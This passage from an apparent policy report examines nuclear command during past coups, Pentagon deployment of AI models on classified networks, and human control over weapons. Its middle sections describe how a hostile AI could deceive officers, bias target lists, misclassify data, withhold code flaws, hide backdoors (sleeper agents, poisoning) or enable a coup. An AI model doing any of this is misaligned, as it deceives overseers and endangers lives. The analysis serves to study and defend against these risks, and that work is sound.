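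Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet diplomat, explains in his chapter of the collection why the plotters didn't need the president's briefcase. The other two briefcases, held by Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, normally only let them advise the president. But if the president's briefcase stayed out of contact long enough, and the forces had already received a preliminary order, the other two could be used to authorize a launch. Like Perimeter, this arrangement could not distinguish a dead president from one whose telephone was cut off. Sokov concludes that three officials acting together could take over nuclear command. They could raise the alert and order retaliation if the warning system reported an attack, but he doesn't know whether they could have launched without such a warning.

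Many officers obeyed. One submarine commander later said that all the Northern Fleet's missile submarines went on alert on 19 August. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk recalled that ground crews loaded nuclear weapons onto attack aircraft, something he had never seen before, and that aircrews received envelopes containing arming codes and targets. The aircrews were at one hour's notice to take off. Later that morning, their superiors extended this to four hours. The head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, openly opposed the coup but could not prevent these preparations, because the order came from above him.

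Tertrais's introduction to the same collection gives a more reassuring version, in which the chiefs of the three strategic services cut the plotters off from the nuclear command system. If they did, they probably either acted after the alert had gone out or left the plotters with other ways to send orders. Both versions rest mostly on individual testimony. Nobody is known to have ordered a launch, and Sokov thinks the plotters raised the alert to warn the West not to interfere. But for some hours people who had just overthrown their president were in charge of armed nuclear forces, and a false alarm then could have been very dangerous.

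### Ukraine's inherited weapons

The Soviet Union began withdrawing its smaller nuclear weapons from most of its republics in 1990, after nationalists in Azerbaijan reportedly tried to seize some near Baku. One participant said that a crowd blocked the runway as bombers prepared to fly the weapons out, and that a bomber fired its cannon into the concrete to scare people away. By the spring of 1991, the remaining weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

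When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Ukraine had roughly 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, controlled their use. He was supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over a special telephone link before any launch, but Sokov notes that they had no way to stop him.

Custody depended on which country the officers chose to serve. In February 1992 about half the officers of a heavy bomber division at Uzin swore loyalty to Ukraine, and their commander, Mikhail Bashkirov, says he refused an order to move the bombers to Russia. Shaposhnikov, by then head of the former Soviet republics' joint forces, cabled troops in Russia to swear loyalty to Russia. The cable also went to Ukraine, supposedly by mistake. In April, possibly in response, Ukraine's president placed the strategic forces in Ukraine under its defense ministry.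 In May the staff of two warhead stores swore loyalty to Ukraine, which gave the country physical control of some warheads. Ukraine still lacked the codes, and Moscow had reportedly removed the targeting data from the cruise missile warheads.

Ukraine might have overcome the codes. A Ukrainian military study concluded that the country could in principle take control of the weapons, and Russian experts thought it would need only nine months. But the study advised against trying, because Ukraine lacked the industry to maintain a nuclear force and the missiles could not hit anything closer than the Urals. Under American pressure, and in return for compensation and security assurances, Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. The codes would have delayed thieves for longer than they would have delayed a state with its own missile engineers. An advanced AI might have similar technical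 skills to those engineers, but it would still need people to do the physical work on the warheads.

### Incirlik, Wagner, General Milley and Pakistan

Turkey's attempted coup in July 2016 involved Incirlik, an air base where outside experts believe the United States stored about 50 nuclear bombs. Turkish authorities cut the base's outside electricity for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander, accusing him of helping the plotters. American troops held the bombs in underground vaults, and the commander had no codes for them. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to take one.

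In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries occupied a Russian military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove toward Moscow. Many soldiers along the way let them pass. Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, claimed that some of the mercenaries reached the Voronezh-45 nuclear storage site but could not get inside. Nobody has confirmed this, and American officials said they had seen no sign that nuclear weapons were at risk.

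On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, was worried about President Trump. He gathered officers from the Pentagon's war room and told them to include him if a launch order came, according to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's *Peril* (2021). Milley later told the Senate that he was in the chain of communication, not the chain of command. Trump was still the lawful president, and custody of the weapons and launch codes had not changed. But if Trump had ordered a launch and Milley had objected, the officers would have had to decide whether the objection counted. Some critics thought Milley had weakened civilian control by putting them in that position.

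In Pakistan, the army has repeatedly removed civilian leaders without losing control of the nuclear program. After the military ruler Zia ul-Haq died in 1988, the new president kept the program's secret files from the prime minister and gave them to the army when he was forced out in 1993. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former Pakistani officer, considers the command system robust and professional. Feaver is less reassured, because the same system produced the scientist A. Q. Khan's network, which sold nuclear technology abroad. A change of government matters less where the army already has the weapons. A split within the army would be much more dangerous, and Pakistan has not yet had one that affected control of the weapons.

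### Forged authority and real factions

These crises are some evidence that officers would resist a strange order. Thiry stalled, Bashkirov refused, and Milley tried to add a check of his own. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge had nearly always been prudent. But the officers at Khabarovsk obeyed, because their order came through the normal chain of command. Officers seem to hesitate when they know that authority is in dispute, so a hostile AI that forged an order would try to keep them from learning of any dispute.

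Thiry also had days to think, which an American missile crew would not have. Officers with time would probably call someone to confirm the order, but an AI that had corrupted their communications could answer the call itself. De Gaulle thought his commanders would recognize a genuine nuclear order by his voice. That would be a poor safeguard now that AI can imitate voices.

Even genuine messages can mislead. On the last morning of the Algerian revolt, the Sahara command was still sending telexes urging its troops to support the rebels, even though its commander had met Challe in person and come away convinced that the rebels had lost. A face-to-face meeting is much harder to fake than a telex, but it is slow, and few officers in a silo or a submarine could have one.

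Backing a faction might be easier for an AI than inventing an authority, because the faction's leaders would already have rank, followers and perhaps codes. The AI could help them cut off the lawful leader so that authority passed to them, as the KGB did to Gorbachev. It could also influence officers who were waiting to see who would win. The plotters in Algeria could count on about 25,000 of the roughly 480,000 French troops there, so the outcome depended heavily on the rest. If undecided officers want to join the winning side, false reports that others have joined the rebels could persuade them to do the same. The AI would then depend on the faction it had helped, unless it could keep deceiving or persuading its leaders.

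Too few of these crises have occurred to show how officers usually behave. Governments keep most of the records secret, and witnesses have reasons to make themselves look loyal or brave. No nuclear-armed state has yet fallen into a long civil war with rival governments giving orders to the same missile crews. The Soviet collapse came closest, but Russia quickly took over the command system. These disputes also involved people whom officers knew or could find out about. An AI posing as a president would have to keep the real one from contradicting it. Two days into the generals' revolt in Algeria, de Gaulle went on television and told soldiers not to obey the generals, and many conscripts there heard him on their own transistor radios.

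## Could AI models on classified networks become a route to command?

A hostile AI would not need to forge an order or back a faction if an armed force had already installed it. Commercial AI models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks, where they help staffs choose targets. There is no public evidence that one has given an order to a unit or fired a weapon. But a model on these networks is already behind the air gap, and staff have been told to use it.

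### How the models got there

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, an American data-analysis company. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a March 2026 court document. Claude was still the only chatbot on classified networks in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. That month Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told technology executives that he wanted models at every classification level.

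*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon went from one authorized vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks. Breaking Defense reported seven newly cleared firms in a headline, so the eight may include Anthropic. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the Pentagon for not adding evaluators, lawyers or test facilities to match, although a January strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release.

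The push extends to top-secret systems. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks. He has set up a task force to assess how to deploy commercial models safely on both organizations' most sensitive networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report from May. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that in October Michael ordered a broader study of the security approvals and access that vendors need.

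Many more people have access to GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon announced in December 2025 for over three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal started with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. It handles only unclassified information, so a hostile model there would still have to cross an air gap to reach classified networks.

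### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The Pentagon turned to other vendors because it could not agree with Anthropic on who sets the limits on a model's military use. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". In March, Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation shut the company out of Pentagon contracts and barred contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

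The Pentagon's supporters argue that commanders can't rely on a tool if its maker can veto lawful uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that if it reserves control over lawful uses, the military can't be sure the tool will work when needed. Anthropic answered that its usage policy rules out uses its models are not ready for, and that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

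Federal courts have ruled differently on the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic. On 27 August a judge in California called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless", but the ruling covered only one designation (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision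 had been reported by early December.

The appeals court's majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained Claude Gov and could in theory push updates to it, which is true of every vendor and its model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic's limits on the use of its models can't be the whole difference between it and OpenAI either, since OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

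Removing Claude took months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. A force that discovered a hostile model could switch it off much faster, but only if the staff could do without it until a replacement was ready.

Anthropic's models are still available in parts of the US government. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By 1 December, vetted cybersecurity teams across the US public sector could use Claude Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

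### The June memorandum

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders national security agencies to adopt advanced AI models faster and from several vendors, and gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Agencies must also use contracts or other means to ensure that, without the government's knowledge and approval, no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

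The ban on unapproved changes would help against a hostile AI that had taken over a vendor and wanted to alter models already in the field. It would not help if the model was already hostile when the vendor delivered it. It could even delay the response, because a vendor that discovered the problem would need the government's approval before disabling the model. The memorandum requires systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor and correct them, but this leaves the government to notice the problem.

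Opinions differ on whether the government can do that job. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, praises the plan for in-house testing and a dedicated test range. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the memorandum changes less than its rhetoric suggests and doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry it out. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office to ensure the models are reliable and directs no funding to that work.

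The memorandum also rescinds a Biden-era memorandum. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says the earlier memorandum explicitly banned AI-controlled nuclear launches. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons. Congress's 2024 statement of policy and Strategic Command's promise to keep a human in the loop remain in place. Nothing public suggests that anyone plans to let a model launch missiles.

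### A thousand targets in a day

Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Staff used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps them pick targets. The campaign grew to 13,000 strikes in 38 days. A book on Maven says the program has since reached 5,000 targets in one day.

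There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so one reviewer who checked 1,000 targets in sequence, without sleeping, would have about 86 seconds for each. More reviewers working side by side would have longer:

| Reviewers on duty at any time | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 14 minutes |
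| 100 | 2.4 hours | 29 minutes |

If two people had to check every target separately, these times would halve. The single reviewer is a worst case and probably unrealistic, because a large headquarters can assign dozens of people to the task and may have studied many of the targets before the war. The military says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026). That could describe a careful or a hurried review, and the number of reviewers is not public.

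A hostile model with this job could deceive commanders by influencing which plausible targets reached the top of Maven's list and which ones nobody saw. But it would not direct the force. Pilots would not bomb their own base, for example, just because it was on the list.

### Four ways to do harm from the inside

Biased recommendations would be hard to tell from honest mistakes. Frontier models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of the short factual questions on one benchmark, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Targeting software that works from real intelligence should do much better, but suppose a hostile model raised its error rate from 5 to 6 percent. Auditors who accepted a 5 percent risk of a false alarm would need to check about 3,100 targets against the original intelligence to have an 80 percent chance of noticing, which is three days' worth at the pace of the campaign's opening.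 Checking is still the right safeguard, and it detects a larger bias sooner, but a hostile model could get a particular building bombed with a single false recommendation.

A model could also alter the data that other people and systems rely on. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to test an AI system that would decide how secret information is. If the pilot succeeds, the system would become the single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which until now only designated officials could make. A hostile model could keep a report from an officer who needed it by marking it too secret, or expose a plan to an enemy by not marking it secret enough. The Pentagon would have good reasons to automate, since officials face a backlog of about 140 million paper pages and make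 many errors. The best check would be to keep the original records where the model can't change them and have officials regularly reclassify a random sample.

Flawed code could outlast the model that wrote it. The Pentagon's September rules require a person to approve AI-written changes to critical functions, but models now work much faster than reviewers. According to unwire.hk, one analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used Claude Mythos Preview to review 138 code repositories in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. Some of the organizations in the same pilot program reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months. Finding these flaws strengthens defense, but an analyst who reviews more than 11 repositories a day can't tell whether the model withheld a flaw it had found. Managers could plant known flaws to see whether the model reports them, and have another company's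 model search the same code.

AI agents with permission to act are the most direct route to command because they don't need anyone to follow their advice. WIRED reported in October that a contractor for the consulting company Accenture had connected a personal Claude agent to a Pentagon system on its unclassified network. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), the agent reportedly had administrative access for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. There is no evidence that the agent reached a classified network or meant harm, but if the report is right, the usual technical checks failed: narrow permissions, records that the agent can't edit, and a person's approval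 for any step with serious consequences.

It is unclear how common military agents are. In September an official complained to Vincent that they could not build any on GenAI.mil. By November an Army captain had described one that cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. His team builds such tools on platforms including GenAI.mil and Maven. The AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 also had wide permissions, and their developers were often slow to notice the break-ins.

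### Can a model hide what it will do?

All four routes are more dangerous if a model can pass its tests and then behave differently. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published an experiment in which they added malicious documents to the training text of models of four sizes. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Those documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. That model had trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest, so an attacker does not seem to need more malicious documents to poison a bigger model.

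Gibberish, however, is harmless and easy to notice. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to bias a target list, or that the behavior would survive the further training that companies give a model before release. Frontier models are also much larger than the ones tested. An attacker would still have to get the documents into the training data and the trigger to the model. On a classified intelligence network, delivering the trigger might be easier, because analysts collect what foreigners write and may ask a model to read it.

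The people who train a model can plant subtler behavior in it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Training the largest models against examples of bad behavior sometimes taught them to recognize their trigger better and hide the behavior. Because the team planted the behavior deliberately, the experiment does little to show how often it would arise by accident.

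Testers can sometimes detect a hidden objective in a model. In an Anthropic exercise published in 2025, four teams looked for one that colleagues had trained into a model, and three found it. The fourth team failed. It could only chat with the model and had no access to its training data or inner workings. Pentagon testers who get only a chat window would be in the same position, and the June memorandum's public text does not require vendors to give them more.

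### The argument about AI-enabled coups

A model might be secretly loyal to a person. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse, as many French conscripts in Algeria did in 1961. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would not need their cooperation.

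They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or a general could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. The leaders of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to themselves, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few officials could keep the best systems for themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, gaining power until a coup was possible. The second scenario applies almost unchanged to a hostile AI, except that the AI would be loyal to its own goals rather than to a company's leaders.

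Davidson and his co-authors want companies to set and enforce rules against such misuse and to audit models for secret loyalties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The rules against misuse are hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's position. A model must be able to refuse its user if it is to refuse to help with a coup, and the appeals court counted Claude's refusals of government requests as evidence of risk, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The Pentagon has a point that a model that refuses an order during a battle could get people killed. A shared list of orders that no military model should follow might satisfy both sides, but someone would have to decide what goes on it.

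Today's deployments are far from this scenario. The models only give advice, so officers can ignore one they no longer trust. OpenAI says its contracts forbid "high-stakes automated decisions". The models have no launch authority, and access to a top-secret network does not supply the codes or crews needed to fire a nuclear missile. Most other weapons also need people to load, fuel or launch them. These are good reasons to think no current model could command a force, but they depend on choices that a government can change.

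Logging offers limited protection. A network can record every question put to a model and every action an agent takes, which would help investigators afterward and might discourage human plotters. But the records can help stop an attack only if they are read in time, and at 1,000 targets a day the reader would probably be another AI.

### Would rival models fail together?

In September, Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake, mainly because he worried that its vendor might fall behind competitors. Using several models should also make capture harder, because a model that tilted a target list would have to escape detection by rival models with no reason to cover for it.

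A second model adds much less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, as with two officers checking the same launch order. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

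Those were accidental errors on test questions, and hidden loyalties may spread less easily. In a 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning", one model passed a preference to another through seemingly unrelated training data. This generally worked only when the two models shared a base model, which suggests that a hostile trait could pass from one version of a company's model to the next without reaching competitors' models. Poisoned documents on the public web are a more likely way to affect several companies at once, because the companies all train on much of the same text.

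Rival models can also run inside the same software. Palantir's Maven stayed in place when the Pentagon replaced Claude, and an intruder who controlled Maven could change any model's inputs or the answers that staff saw. NATO's operational command also uses Maven. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that on 27 November Poland signed a five-year deal for it worth about $300 million. Poland's defense minister said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces and that his country would hold "all the keys", but Palantir still writes the software.

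## Will the demand for speed remove the human checks?

Officers can overrule a bad recommendation from an AI model only if they have time to examine it, and many people who study military AI expect that time to shrink. They argue that faster weapons leave less time for decisions, and that rival armed forces automate to keep up with one another. Human approval then becomes the slowest step, so commanders cut it back until officers still press a button but no longer judge the recommendation. At that point, a hostile AI that supplied the recommendations would in effect direct the weapons without breaking a code or forging an order.

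Each step is easier to defend for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones.

### Faster weapons and the time to decide

A ship under missile attack may not have time for a person to judge every missile. If its radar detects missiles 25 kilometers away, they arrive in 100 seconds at 250 meters per second, about the speed of an airliner, or in 25 seconds at 1,000 meters per second. An officer who needs ten seconds to judge each missile can judge ten of the slower ones but only two of the faster ones, which is why Phalanx and Aegis have automatic modes. Much of war is slower, and planners usually lose little by spending an extra day checking whether a building is a barracks or a school.

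Long-range nuclear missiles have not become much faster. One still takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, so any change in the time available for decisions has to come from how people use those minutes. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, argues that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for judgment, and that commanders may receive options written by algorithms. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, hoped instead that AI would save time, letting him offer a president options within a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours, according to remarks quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

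Cotton has a point, because faster staff work can give a leader longer to think. If software cut five minutes from the analysis of a warning, a president with five minutes to decide would have ten. But the software that prepares the options also affects which ones the president sees, and even with ten minutes, the president may not think to ask whether any were left out.

### Do rivals automate?

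Conventional forces are automating, and their leaders often give speed as the reason. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Defense Secretary Hegseth said when he announced the planned drone command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. But jamming also pushed Ukraine's drone makers toward autonomy, and uncrewed weapons are cheaper, so armed forces would probably keep automating even if the time pressure eased.

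Nuclear forces have used automation mainly for supporting work. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes narrow tools that detect launches, predict equipment failures and train operators. One tool, Pathfinder, combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the North American warning command. The data used to be held in separate systems, and combining it lets operators assess threats faster. But officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking NORAD's output against separate sensor data, so a combined picture is safe only if officers can still make that check.

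In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that automating nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground to competitors, and they cite the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent. Such a state might fear that a rival's AI would find its submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defenses good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they also cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if the rival had a superintelligent AI. Rendall and colleagues answer that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

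A frightened government doesn't have to hand the launch decision to a machine. It could disperse its missiles or give its officers advance authority to launch, as American presidents once did. Either step would leave the decision with people but weaken the safeguards against an unauthorized launch.

### When approval becomes a delay

The Pentagon has begun to treat the delay caused by some human approvals as a risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September 2026 order on counter-drone equipment. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Lawyers should review a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and anyone who waits more than 30 days for an approval must tell Hegseth's office. This is reasonable when soldiers are under drone attack. The order is only indirect evidence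 that the demand for speed erodes human checks, because it speeds up approval to field equipment but does not change the rules for using it.

Nuclear leaders have a strong reason to resist the same pressure, because a president who let a machine launch would give up the office's most consequential power. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, then the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, told a 2025 panel covered by TWZ that a human would always make the decision and that "that human will be the president". But some earlier presidents also wanted to keep the decision, and they still gave commanders advance authority because they were more afraid of losing the ability to retaliate.

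Other steps in the process are less closely guarded. On the same panel, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposed letting AI choose the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces. He said a human operator could not tell which of many paths an enemy had compromised. He also wanted a human in the loop in case the data was corrupt. That human would probably add little protection, since an operator who can't tell which paths are safe can't easily tell whether the AI has chosen a bad one. An AI that chose the routes could not forge a launch order without the codes, but it might delay or lose a real one.

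### When approval becomes a formality

In a hypothetical case, software recommends 1,000 strikes, and 10 of the recommendations are wrong. A careful reviewer might miss two of the errors, and a hurried reviewer might miss nine. In both cases, the records would show that a person approved every strike. The protection that an approval rule gives therefore depends on how carefully people review the recommendations.

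Automation bias is one reason a reviewer might miss so many errors. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the answers.

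The participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Trained officers might do better, although the Patriot crews of 2003 had training and trusted their computers anyway. If the pattern holds in the military, a short introduction to AI could be worse than none. The Pentagon has made AI models available to three million people through GenAI.mil, and many of them probably know only a little about how the models fail.

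Reviewers also need somebody to check whether the software is still working properly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO review of 10 of more than 300 military AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets. Six of the 10 officials surveyed had found risks in using their systems in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment, which is discouraging because monitoring is one of the cheaper safeguards. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only 3 of its 10 positions by February. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

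### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and last revised in 2023. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It has never clearly defined "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each shot. It also does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the revision came out. Senior officials must conduct a special review of certain autonomous weapons.

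NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is misleading if "in the loop" means approving each engagement, because Phalanx can fire without it. Outsiders also can't easily check how strict the reviews are. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

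President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* lists the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command among its aims, and calls for rigorous testing. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the call for testing as a sign of new caution. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), however, asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

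The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, and it is unclear whether it has finished one. Until it publishes one, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the old phrase about human judgment will remain.

### Nuclear pledges and what they leave open

Most nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists the commitments below.

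| Commitment | What it promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Which actions are critical |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning, targeting and advice |
| Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in executing a president's nuclear decisions | How the president reaches a decision |
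| China, November 2025 | People "take the ultimate responsibility" and control the weapons | Whether they must approve each step |
| India, February 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | What counts as control |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | What machines may do as well |

Pakistan supports the principle too and has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

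The joint promise by Britain, France and the United States is the broadest because it covers "informing" nuclear decisions as well as executing them. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. The promise ought to cover early warning and AI advisers, but an officer who reads an AI's summary and passes it on is arguably a human in the loop, even if the officer has no means of checking it. The Biden–Xi statement does not address how AI informs decisions, so both presidents could keep it while software detected the attack, estimated its size, chose the targets for retaliation and recommended a response.

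No two of these governments have agreed on definitions or a way to check compliance, and Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. The pledges still make it embarrassing for a government to announce an automatic launch system, and they give its officers something to cite when they object to one.

### The Senate's proposed ban

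Section 1638 only states a policy, but in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a binding ban in its draft of the annual defense act for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

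For autonomous weapons in general, the draft would spell out much of what the directive leaves vague. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and switch it to manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect data on failures and near misses. These provisions would help against a hostile AI as well as an unreliable one, as long as the AI could not alter the records or disable the manual controls. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to slow its adoption.

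The draft relies on DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, to make sure these weapons work against enemies who adapt. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, even though the new tests are harder than the old ones. Without enough testers, the requirement for realistic testing could become a formality.

The committee's text had not become law by early December. House and Senate committee leaders were still working on a joint version at the end of November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that party leaders were considering attaching the act to a government funding bill. The act's main obstacles are disputes over total defense spending and Iran, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers, according to Legal 500's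 *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). These disputes have little to do with AI. No public information shows whether the final text will include the nuclear ban.

### Joint command networks

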